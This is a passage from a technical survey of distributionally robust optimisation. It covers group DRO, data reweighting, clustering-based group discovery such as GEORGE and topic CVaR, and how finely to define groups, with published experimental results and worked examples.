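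The third theorem applies to finite data and to any model with a single real-valued output that is differentiable in its parameters, including a deep network. Its proof turns the adversary's weights into part of the loss. The adversary gives larger weights to examples with higher losses, so the factor by which it scales example $i$ can be written as $h(\ell_i)$, where $h$ is non-decreasing. At a stationary point of the DRO problem,

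$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(\ell_i)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

This is also the condition for a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is $h(\ell)$ times the original slope.

For a KL ball, $h(\ell)$ is proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ depends on the radius and the losses. Consider the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's output, signed so that it is positive when the model favours the example's recorded label. Its slope is $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$. When $\gamma = 1$, the adversary multiplies this slope by $1+e^{-m}$, up to a constant factor, which gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss. A mislabelled example with a margin of $-5$ influences the model about twice as strongly as an example with a margin of $0$ under the logistic loss, but about 148 times as strongly under the exponential loss.

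Training with the steeper loss generally still targets the lowest error rate on the training distribution, so it does not make the classifier more robust to shifts. In regression, by contrast, the same loss, such as squared error, is usually used for both training and testing, so lowering the worst-case training loss can make the model more robust as measured by the test loss. The model is still sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues advise making sure that a regression data set has none before using this kind of DRO.

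For classification, where their remedy is to weight whole groups, they suggest grouping the data by something that might plausibly change, such as the class, a subcategory, or the time and place of collection. With a chi-square ball of moderate radius $\rho$ over the groups, the worst-case error rate is

$$R + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g - R)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data and $R_g$ is its error rate. The second term measures how unequally the mistakes fall on the groups.

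The formula also shows that, with one example per group, the objective cannot distinguish a classifier that fails the minority from one that spreads the same number of errors evenly. Consider two classifiers that each misclassify 100 of the 1,000 examples in the earlier data set, which has 900 majority and 100 minority examples. The first misclassifies the entire minority, and the second misclassifies a tenth of each population. With two groups and $\rho = 0.5$, their worst-case error rates are 31% and 10%. With one example per group, every $R_g$ is either zero or one, so the sum under the root is $R(1-R)$ and depends only on the overall error rate. Both classifiers then have a worst-case error rate of 31%.

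Hu and colleagues merged the classes of four data sets into broader ones and treated the original classes as groups. On all four, DRO over single examples had higher error rates than ERM, both ordinarily and under the worst shift between groups. DRO over the groups had the lowest worst-case error rate every time, but it increased the ordinary error rate. On a letter-recognition task, it lowered the worst-case rate from 52.1% to 43.0% and roughly doubled the ordinary rate, from 17.5% to 34.2%. The linear models in these experiments cannot fit every example, so reducing the error on one group can increase it on another.

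### DRO as training on a reweighted data set

In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove that any local minimum of group DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of the groups. If no weighted average of the group losses' gradients were zero there, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss. The largest loss would then fall too, so the point would not be a local minimum. The result also holds for infinite families of distributions under further conditions that are easy to meet when all the examples lie in a bounded region.

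They also prove a converse for a version of DRO that subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss and minimises $\max_g (L_g - r_g)$. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of ordinary training on any mixture of the groups, it is also a local minimum of this problem when $r_g = L_g(\theta^*)$. Every group's $L_g - r_g$ is then zero at $\theta^*$, so a nearby model could lower the maximum only by lowering every group's loss, which would also lower the loss on the mixture.

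For convex losses, the two results together imply that this form of DRO is equivalent to ERM on a particular mixture, which depends on the choice of groups and constants. For non-convex losses, the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$ and two group losses, $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny multiple of $w^2$ added. The worst-group loss is minimised at $w = 0$, but the equal mixture of the two losses has a local maximum there, so gradient descent on the mixture moves away from the DRO solution.

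Even when an equivalent mixture exists, finding it may be no easier than solving the DRO problem. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with the common shortcut of sampling every group equally often. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, which reached 66.4%. However, Słowik and Bottou cite unpublished work by David Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved large networks' worst-group performance as much as regularised group DRO did.

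### Networks that fit every example

All of this assumes that the model still has training loss to trade off between groups. Large, overparameterised networks can often fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, which is called interpolating the data. The weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$ is then close to zero for any weights, so a model that is optimal for ERM is also nearly optimal for group DRO.

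Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that it matters a great deal whether the model fits its training data perfectly. They trained large image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, with four or six groups per dataset. They compared the usual settings with two ways of preventing a perfect fit: a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

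| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Usual settings | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both methods had at least 99% training accuracy even in the worst group, so the poor test results came from failure to generalise. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but this overlooks Waterbirds, where group DRO was 17 points better even though both models classified every training image correctly.

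The penalty had to be 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, strong enough that the model could no longer fit every training example. ERM then fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept 97.5% there, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, and only early stopping worked for it.

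Regularised ERM is a weak baseline, since regularisation made it worse on the smallest groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods for worst-group accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still higher by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

Group DRO also helps on much smaller data sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied it to models with training sets of 800 to 1,205 examples. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose noticeably on most data sets, but on one of them accuracy rose for the minority and fell for the majority.

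Regularisation makes group DRO effective, because the group weights would stop mattering if the model fit the training data perfectly. But it also keeps the model from memorising wrong labels, so the losses on mislabelled examples stay high. This does little harm with four large groups, because the ordinary examples in each group dilute the mislabelled ones. If there are thousands of tiny groups, a group may have too few ordinary examples to do this, and the mislabelled examples would keep their weight.

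### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the interpolation problem for any method that trains on a weighted loss, whether the weights are fixed or change at every step. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta_\theta \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\, x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i - y_i\big),$$

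so training only ever adds multiples of the inputs $x_i$ to the starting parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end there.

For example, let the two inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with labels $1$ and $-1$, and let the parameters start at zero. Training ends at $(1,-1,0)$ whether the two examples have equal weight or one has 99% of the total weight. The weights affect only how quickly the model fits each example.

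The training error is guaranteed to reach zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at some positive value. This guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that drives some weights to zero. In the usual group DRO loop, though, the weights barely move once every loss is close to zero, because each round then multiplies them by almost one. Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model on six images of handwritten digits. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

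They extend the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss, where the difference between the weighted and unweighted models shrinks as the width grows. A penalty on the parameters changes this only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below a small value $\varepsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most roughly a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues needing such a strong penalty.

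With the logistic loss, a linear model's parameters keep growing because the loss never reaches zero. But their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. The weights do not affect that direction either.

Zhai and colleagues point out two main restrictions of their theory. It covers only linear models and extremely wide networks, which may behave differently from ordinary networks, and it assumes that training never stops early. Later work has kept the main conclusion. *Contextures* (2025) restates it as the claim that reweighting cannot improve on ERM because the resulting models are too similar, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that loss weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

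Early stopping can help because the weights still determine what the model learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the two rare ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, its progress was balanced across all the distinctions by step 70.

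In a simplified model with squared loss, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it appears in the labels. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, distinctions between common classes appear about $\sqrt{R}$ times as strongly as those between rare classes. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency removes this difference without changing the final model. The same reasoning suggests a risk for very fine groups. If most of the weight is on wrong labels, the network may learn those labels early, and stopping training early would then not prevent the damage.

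### Language models that see most examples once

Interpolation is less of a concern in much of today's language-model training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* that in post-training, which adapts a general language model to particular tasks and preferences, the model sees most examples at most once. It has little opportunity to memorise them, so the weights should keep their influence throughout training, whether that helps or harms the model.

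Zang and colleagues treat each data source as a group and direct training to whichever source currently seems worst. In supervised fine-tuning, the worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps, with a range of 3 to 124 across experiments. In reinforcement learning, the average was 20. Their method improved results on the worst source, but they tested it on large groups rather than fine-grained ones. The method also updates its estimate for a source only when it trains on that source, so with thousands of tiny groups most estimates would be out of date.

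Reinforcement learning has a problem similar to vanishing loss. Panaganti and colleagues argue that prompts a model has nearly solved provide little further learning signal, while hard prompts remain unsolved. Uniform sampling devotes much of the training to easy prompts, so their method shifts weight towards harder groups. However, a prompt with a wrong reference answer would also look hard, and would keep looking hard as training continued.

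Group DRO can worsen performance even with few groups. *STaR-DRO* reports a test on messages between patients and clinicians, with 1,268 training sentences and nine categories of communication as groups. The most common category had 930 annotations and the rarest had 26. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, on the three smaller of four Llama models. The average drop was 1.9 points for the main categories and 1.6 for their subcategories. *STaR-DRO* attributes this to noisy loss estimates from batches with few examples of some groups, and to extra weight on groups that are not persistently hard. Its alternative averages each group's loss over time and only adds weight to the hard groups. This improved both scores on all four models.

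## Finding groups by clustering

A very small group has too few other examples to dilute a wrong label, while larger groups drawn at random also dilute the real minorities. Clustering puts similar examples together, which can produce groups large enough to dilute outliers but different enough from one another to be worth reweighting. It also avoids labelling groups by hand. Standard group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out.

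The earlier data set of 1,000 examples has 890 ordinary examples with a loss of 0.2, 100 minority examples with a loss of 1.0, and ten wrong labels with a loss of 5.0. One wrong label raises the mean loss of a group of 100 by about 0.05, whether the group is a coherent cluster or a random sample. A random group of 100 contains about ten minority examples, which raise its mean by 0.08, while a cluster of all 100 minority examples has a mean 0.8 higher than the ordinary examples. Clustering therefore makes the minority's effect on a group's mean loss ten times as large without increasing the effect of scattered outliers.

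Clustering also limits the distributions that the adversary can build. If the groups are the two true populations, the ten mislabelled examples share a group with 890 others, so together they can never have more than 1.1% of the weight. The adversary can still make the minority more common, which might well happen in future data.

All of this assumes that the outliers are scattered across the clusters, which is not always true.

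### How GEORGE works

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed GEORGE, a method for classes that contain unlabelled subclasses. It clusters the internal features of an ordinary classifier. These features should separate subclasses on which the classifier's accuracy differs, because its predictions depend only on the features. If two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and the wider the gap, the easier it is to tell the subclasses apart.

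The method has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM, using only the class labels.
2. Record the activations of the network's last hidden layer for every example, and reduce them to one or two dimensions. The usual tool is UMAP, which maps data to fewer dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together.
3. Within each class, fit a Gaussian mixture (a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds) for every number of clusters $k$ from 2 to 10. Keep the $k$ with the highest average silhouette score.
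4. Split each cluster into five. Keep a sub-cluster only if its silhouette score is higher than that of the same points before the split, and only if it has a minimum number of points.
5. Train a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on its worst cluster.

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. If $a$ is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

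$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A point's silhouette score is near 1 if the point is deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 if it is on the border between clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

Step 4 is needed because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These were frequently the rare subclasses on which the classifier did badly. Over-clustering finds them but also produces spurious fragments, which the two conditions are meant to remove. The minimum size directly addresses the problem of very fine groups. Sohoni and colleagues warn that tiny clusters can make group DRO unstable.

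On two data sets, Sohoni and colleagues replaced UMAP with a single number, the "loss component", which measures how far an example's features lie to one side of the decision boundary. They skipped over-clustering on these data sets because it split its range of values into odd intervals. They acknowledge that clustering on the loss component essentially picks out the examples that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong.

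The full procedure takes two to three times as long as ordinary training, mostly because it trains two networks. On CelebA, clustering took 17 minutes and training each network took about three hours.

### Which subclasses the clusters found

The experiments used four image data sets. Waterbirds and CelebA have rare groups that don't fit a misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on land and blond men. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and 95% of the eights have been removed. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify.

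For each weak subclass, the table describes the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster.

| Data set | Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
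| U-MNIST | Eights | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| ISIC | Benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |

Every run reached at least these figures, except that only 80% of runs did so for the eights and 70% for the biopsy cases.

Clustering can still help on Waterbirds despite its low precision. A cluster with 91% recall contains 51 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and at 19% precision it has about 270 images. If the adversary puts all its weight on that cluster, the 51 images get 19% of the total weight, compared with about 1% in ordinary training. The other 220 or so images take most of the weight, but their presence also means that any mislabelled image in the cluster gets less.

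Some of the clusters were subclasses that nobody had labelled. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, the sevens split into two styles, and one small cluster was mostly sevens with a bar through the stem. Accuracy on that cluster was below 90%. Clustering also revealed the biopsy cases in ISIC. It divided the patch-free images, and Sohoni and colleagues then found from the image records that at least 77% of the cases in one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others.

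### Gains over ordinary training

The next table gives test accuracy on the worst subclass, in per cent. The last column shows group DRO with the true subclass labels, and its Waterbirds figure comes from *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023).

| Data set | ERM | GEORGE | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
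| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

Average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. GEORGE reduced the worst-subclass error by an average of 22% across all four data sets, while using the true labels reduced it by 51%.

The gain of up to 22 percentage points in the paper's abstract comes from Waterbirds, with a validation set in which the rare subclasses were more common than in training. Choosing the checkpoint on this set raised GEORGE to 83.3%, against 60.7% for ERM. The best checkpoint still had to be identified using the clusters, but a designer whose validation data resemble the training data should expect a gain closer to the 13 points in the table.

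The clusters probably contributed little to the CelebA gain. Sohoni and colleagues report that GEORGE did poorly there even compared with group DRO over whole classes or random groups. When they instead clustered embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, precision for blond men rose from 14% to 93% and worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%, nearly as high as with true labels. But BiT embeddings did worse than the classifier's own features on the other three data sets, and on the digits they never put the eights in their own cluster.

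The silhouette score would not have helped to choose between them, because BiT embeddings scored much lower on every data set, even CelebA, where they worked far better. A small validation set with true subclass labels would be a more reliable guide.

GEORGE did not help on ISIC, even though its clusters there were among the most accurate. For the biopsy cases, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one was about 0.875 with ERM, with GEORGE and with the true labels. Even group DRO with the true patch labels could not noticeably reduce the training loss on the patch-free images. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder. If so, the adversary was giving extra weight to a real group without any benefit, which clustering alone cannot prevent.

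### Too many clusters

Sohoni and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters instead of letting the silhouette score choose it. On U-MNIST, worst-subclass accuracy changed as follows.

| Clusters per class | Worst-subclass accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

Five clusters per class, close to the true number of digits, gave nearly the same result as the true labels. With 100, group DRO did three points worse than ERM on the measure it is meant to improve. The paper reports similar trends on the other data sets and attributes them to clusters becoming fragmented and less meaningful.

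The training set has roughly 43,500 images, so the 200 clusters averaged more than 200 images each, although some were surely much smaller. The digit data set is also clean by the usual standards. Over-refinement can therefore do harm long before groups shrink to a handful of examples, even without an unusual number of wrong labels.

Splitting a real group does not always do so much harm. Recall for patch-free images in ISIC is only 59% because the clustering often divided them among several clusters. Merging those clusters raises it above 97%. The division was useful because it separated the biopsy cases from the rest. The clustering also split the images with patches by patch colour, which has no medical relevance. The geometry of the features does not distinguish the useful split from the irrelevant one, so someone has to look at the images.

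Using too many clusters also distorts measured robustness. Spurious clusters make the worst-cluster accuracy too low and unstable, and impure clusters make it too high. On Waterbirds, the ERM model had an accuracy of 76.8% on the worst cluster, compared with 63.3% on the worst true subclass. The worst-cluster accuracy was still much more informative than the overall accuracy of 97.3%.

### Topics in a text corpus

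The clearest evidence that groups should be meaningful comes from language modelling. Oren and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which infers topics from words that tend to occur together, to assign each training sentence to the most probable of ten topics. They chose ten because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

Their method, topic CVaR, applies CVaR to topics and caps each topic's weight in proportion to its share of the training data. In each round, the algorithm ranks the topics by their average past loss relative to a simple baseline model for each topic. With ten equally common topics and $\alpha = 0.2$, the two worst topics each get half the weight. Small values of $\alpha$ made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never set it below 0.2. They also gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight and used moving averages of the losses.

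They tested the method on mixtures of Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire sentences. They measured perplexity on held-out reviews, which is the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better). A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32. With the same number of reviews but enough news added to make up 90% of the training data, ordinary training gave a perplexity of 43. Topic CVaR lowered this by 5.5 points, about half of the increase, without labels showing which sentences were reviews. Using the two true sources as groups was only slightly better. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were in neither source.

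Without the topics, the method failed badly. When the adversary could choose any sentences, again with $\alpha = 0.2$, perplexity on the reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture, including the one with no news. Oren and colleagues explain that the worst group could then consist entirely of disfluent sentences that match no real test distribution. The adversary could concentrate on a fifth of the data in both versions, so the cap alone did not prevent over-pessimism, and most of the protection came from the topics.

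News and restaurant reviews are easy to tell apart by vocabulary, however, and LDA might not recover a subtler division. Even with this easy division, topic CVaR did best only on typical reviews about food and service. Ordinary training was still better on some reviews that mentioned accidents or addresses, which LDA may have assigned to topics full of news.

### Partial membership

Assigning each example to exactly one cluster discards information about how doubtful the assignment is. Sohoni and colleagues avoid this in their theory, though not in their main experiments. They estimate the loss of subclass $c$ by averaging over the whole class, with each example's loss multiplied by

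$$w(x,c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \text{class})},$$

which is large where the subclass is unusually common. With the true densities, this estimate is correct on average. If the features of each subclass follow a different Gaussian distribution, and the learner can recover those features, the worst-subclass loss approaches its optimum at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples, as it would with true labels. Both conditions are strong.

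Ghosal and Li turn partial membership into a practical method, PG-DRO. The groups are still combinations of class and background, but a separate classifier estimates the probability $Q_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

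If every membership probability is zero or one, this is group DRO with the usual adjustment for group size. Otherwise, an example that may not belong to a group counts only partly toward that group's loss. Suppose a group has nine images, each with a loss of 0.2, and a tenth image with a loss of 5.0 has an even chance of belonging. Counting the tenth image as half a member raises the group's mean loss to 0.45, rather than the 0.68 it would reach if the image counted fully.

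To compare full and partial membership fairly, Ghosal and Li used probabilities from the same group classifier for both. They trained that classifier in five ways, from using a fully labelled validation set to using no group labels at all. On Waterbirds, partial membership raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points. On CelebA, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points in four cases and made no difference in the fifth. With group labels for 5% of the CelebA validation set (988 images), PG-DRO reached 89.4%, slightly above the 88.7% that group DRO reached with labels for all the training data.

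Partial membership helps when an example's group is uncertain, but not when its class label is wrong. An example's probabilities are zero for every group outside its recorded class, so a landbird labelled "waterbird" belongs entirely to the waterbird groups. PG-DRO also requires the attribute that defines the groups, such as the background, to be specified in advance, so it refines four known groups rather than finding new ones.

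### Clusters of preferences and of pretraining data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model can end up favouring the most common preferences.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated this with 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. Equal thirds of the raters preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. The researchers represented each rater by the average embedding of their chosen responses, plus a measure of length, and sorted the raters into three clusters. Compared with a single reward model for all raters, a separate model for each cluster raised accuracy in predicting choices from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed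 the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. However, the single model was less accurate than random guessing, so the improvement reflects the weak baseline more than the benefit of clustering.

Gopinadh and colleagues found clusters with a silhouette score of only 0.199, but the clusters agreed moderately well with the true groups (0.443 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They attribute the low score to the groups differing in style rather than meaning. They wanted to find differences in style, but in other applications these would be a nuisance. An embedding that reflects length or tone may separate terse from wordy writing when the designer cares about subject matter. Reweighting such clusters changes the style of the training data without giving neglected subjects more weight.

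This method has no adversary, so a cluster of careless raters would spoil only its own reward model, not the other two. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as learning a mixture of reward models and then training the language model for the worst of them. The same cluster would be more dangerous there, because the careless raters might well be the hardest to satisfy. *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in the preferences and prompts within each group, as well as in the group weights. This restores some of the freedom within groups that the adversary loses through grouping.

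Clustering also helps to choose the mixture of text for pretraining. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) refines a mixture of clusters over several rounds, and a model of about a billion parameters trained on the result scored 2% higher on average on reasoning benchmarks than Llama 3.2, a comparable model from Meta. However, improving average benchmark scores and reducing the loss on the worst cluster can require opposite treatment of the same data. For example, a cluster of garbled web pages doesn't improve benchmark scores, so a search for the best average would tend to drop it, whereas a worst-case objective would give it more weight because its loss stays high. Success with clustered pretraining mixtures is therefore weak evidence that group DRO over the same clusters would work.

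### Outliers that form their own cluster

Mislabelled examples are especially likely to end up in the same cluster when the clustering runs within each class on features from a trained network. A dog labelled "cat" still has the features of a dog, so it sits far from the real cats and close to any other dogs labelled "cat". The loss component makes this worse because it groups examples by how wrong the network was about them.

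Sohoni and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by giving a fixed percentage of each subclass the wrong class label. GEORGE still worked once they modified it slightly to discard small clusters. It beat ERM by 3 points on the digits and by 4 on ISIC, but only as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. Above that threshold, they found it difficult to tell a real subclass from a group of errors. They did not try Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the data and even a low error rate would exceed the threshold.

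In the data set of 1,000 examples, any minimum cluster size from 11 to 100 would remove a cluster of ten wrong labels and keep a cluster of the 100 minority examples. If there were 150 similar wrong labels, no minimum size could remove them and still keep the minority examples.

Clusters can make labelling errors easier to find. A person can inspect a few examples from each cluster instead of the whole data set. If a small set of examples with verified labels is available, a training cluster that resembles very few of them probably consists of errors.

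### Groups sorted by difficulty

Some methods group examples by difficulty instead of similarity, which puts the outliers together. Suppose the designer sorts the 1,000 examples by current loss and cuts the list into ten groups of 100. The hardest group contains the ten wrong labels and 90 minority examples, with a mean loss of 1.4. This mean is the CVaR objective at $\alpha = 0.1$, so group DRO over these groups is the same as CVaR over single examples. With 100 groups of ten, the hardest group contains only the ten wrong labels.

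Panaganti and colleagues' method, Prompt-GDRO, groups mathematics problems into ten bins by a language model's recent success rate on them. Bin 0 is defined as the problems with a success rate below 10%, though some of the paper's figure captions read as if it held the solved ones. Unsolvable problems and problems with a wrong reference answer would mostly end up in bin 0.

However, bin 0 did not receive most of the weight. Early in training, the weights were higher for bins with higher success rates than the average prompt. This difference in success rate shrank over time, and for the largest of three models it eventually became slightly negative. The smallest model still had about 45% of its prompts in bin 0 at the end.

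The likely reason is the way the training algorithm, GRPO, scores attempts. The model makes four attempts at each problem and receives a reward $r_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$ for each. The algorithm then computes an advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and makes the attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero. Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages by the weight of the bin, and a multiple of zero is still zero. The loss that drives the weights comes from the same advantages, plus a very small penalty for drifting from the original model, so total failure does not register as a high loss either. Had the adversary used the failure rate as its loss, bin 0 would have been the worst group at every step.

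Two other features limit how large the weights can grow. First, a bin's weight depends on a moving average of its loss, so old differences fade instead of adding up as they do in the usual loop. Second, no bin's multiplier can exceed 15. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, an ordinary form of group DRO concentrated its weight on about 12 groups and raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 37.7%. The version with moving averages spread its weight over about 24 groups and raised worst-group accuracy to 39.6%.

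On a wider set of benchmarks, Prompt-GDRO raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 5 to 7 percentage points for all three models, when each run was measured at its best checkpoint. None of these experiments deliberately added unsolvable problems or wrong answers, and Panaganti and colleagues list noisy rewards among the open questions.

The protection from zero advantages can fail when an attempt matches a wrong reference answer by luck. If one attempt in four does so, its advantage is about 1.7 and the other three have advantages of about −0.6. Training then reinforces the mistaken answer, and the bin's weight multiplies the effect.

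## How fine the groups should be

Clustering puts similar examples together, but the designer still has to choose how many groups to make. Groups that are too large hide failing subgroups, but when groups are too small, noise and outliers determine which one is the worst.

A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose that a minority of $k$ examples has a mean loss $e$ above everyone else's, and that the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In a group of $n$ examples that contains the whole minority, the minority raises the mean by $ke/n$, while chance moves the mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A group smaller than the minority can consist entirely of minority examples, which raises its mean by the full $e$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

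$$\frac{k\,e}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \;\text{ for } n \ge k, \qquad \frac{e\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \;\text{ for } n \le k.$$

The ratio peaks at $n = k$, where the group is exactly the minority. With $k = 100$, $e = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is 8 for a group of 100 but only 2.5 for a group of 1,000 or a group of 10. By this measure, groups ten times too large and ten times too small are equally bad. In practice the small ones are probably worse, because there are more of them and a single wrong label has more effect in each.

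Designers rarely know $k$, and one data set can contain minorities of very different sizes.

### Failures that coarse groups hide

The case for finer groups comes largely from research on fairness. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of clinical risk models by Movva and colleagues, in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. A designer who used only the four categories would miss most of that variation.

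Alloula and colleagues built data sets with a known flaw to study how the choice of groups affects training. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of the other, but is unrelated to the diagnosis in the test data.

A model that classifies images only by the pacemaker gets 87.5% of the training images right, and its worst-group accuracy depends on how the designer divides those images into groups.

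| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 | 87.5% |
| Sex | 2 | 80% |
| Sex and diagnosis | 4 | 80% |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 4 | 0% |
| All three | 8 | 0% |

The number of groups matters less than the attributes that define them. Grouping by sex shows a gap of 15 points, but the adversary cannot close it by reweighting the two groups. Even if all the weight goes to the sex with the weaker correlation, the presence of a pacemaker still predicts the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time. Splitting each of the four sex-and-diagnosis groups in half at random would give eight groups with the same problem, whereas four groups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis are enough to remove the correlation.

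Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on four data sets, using group DRO and three other methods. Some groupings helped a lot, and others left the model worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that a grouping works well if reweighting its groups can bring the training data close to the unbiased test distribution. Splitting the groups more finely, into eight, gave similar results. This suggests that mild over-splitting does little harm, although eight is still very few groups.

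In one case, a chest X-ray model performed better on one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which were present in different proportions of men and women. A performance gap between two groups is therefore weak evidence that they are the right groups to reweight.

### Allowing limited change inside a group

Finer groups also protect against changes in a group's make-up after deployment. If the waterbirds on land are mostly ducks in training and mostly gulls later, the adversary could prepare the model for this only if ducks and gulls were separate groups. But dividing 56 images would produce tiny groups, and no division would help if the training data contained no gulls.

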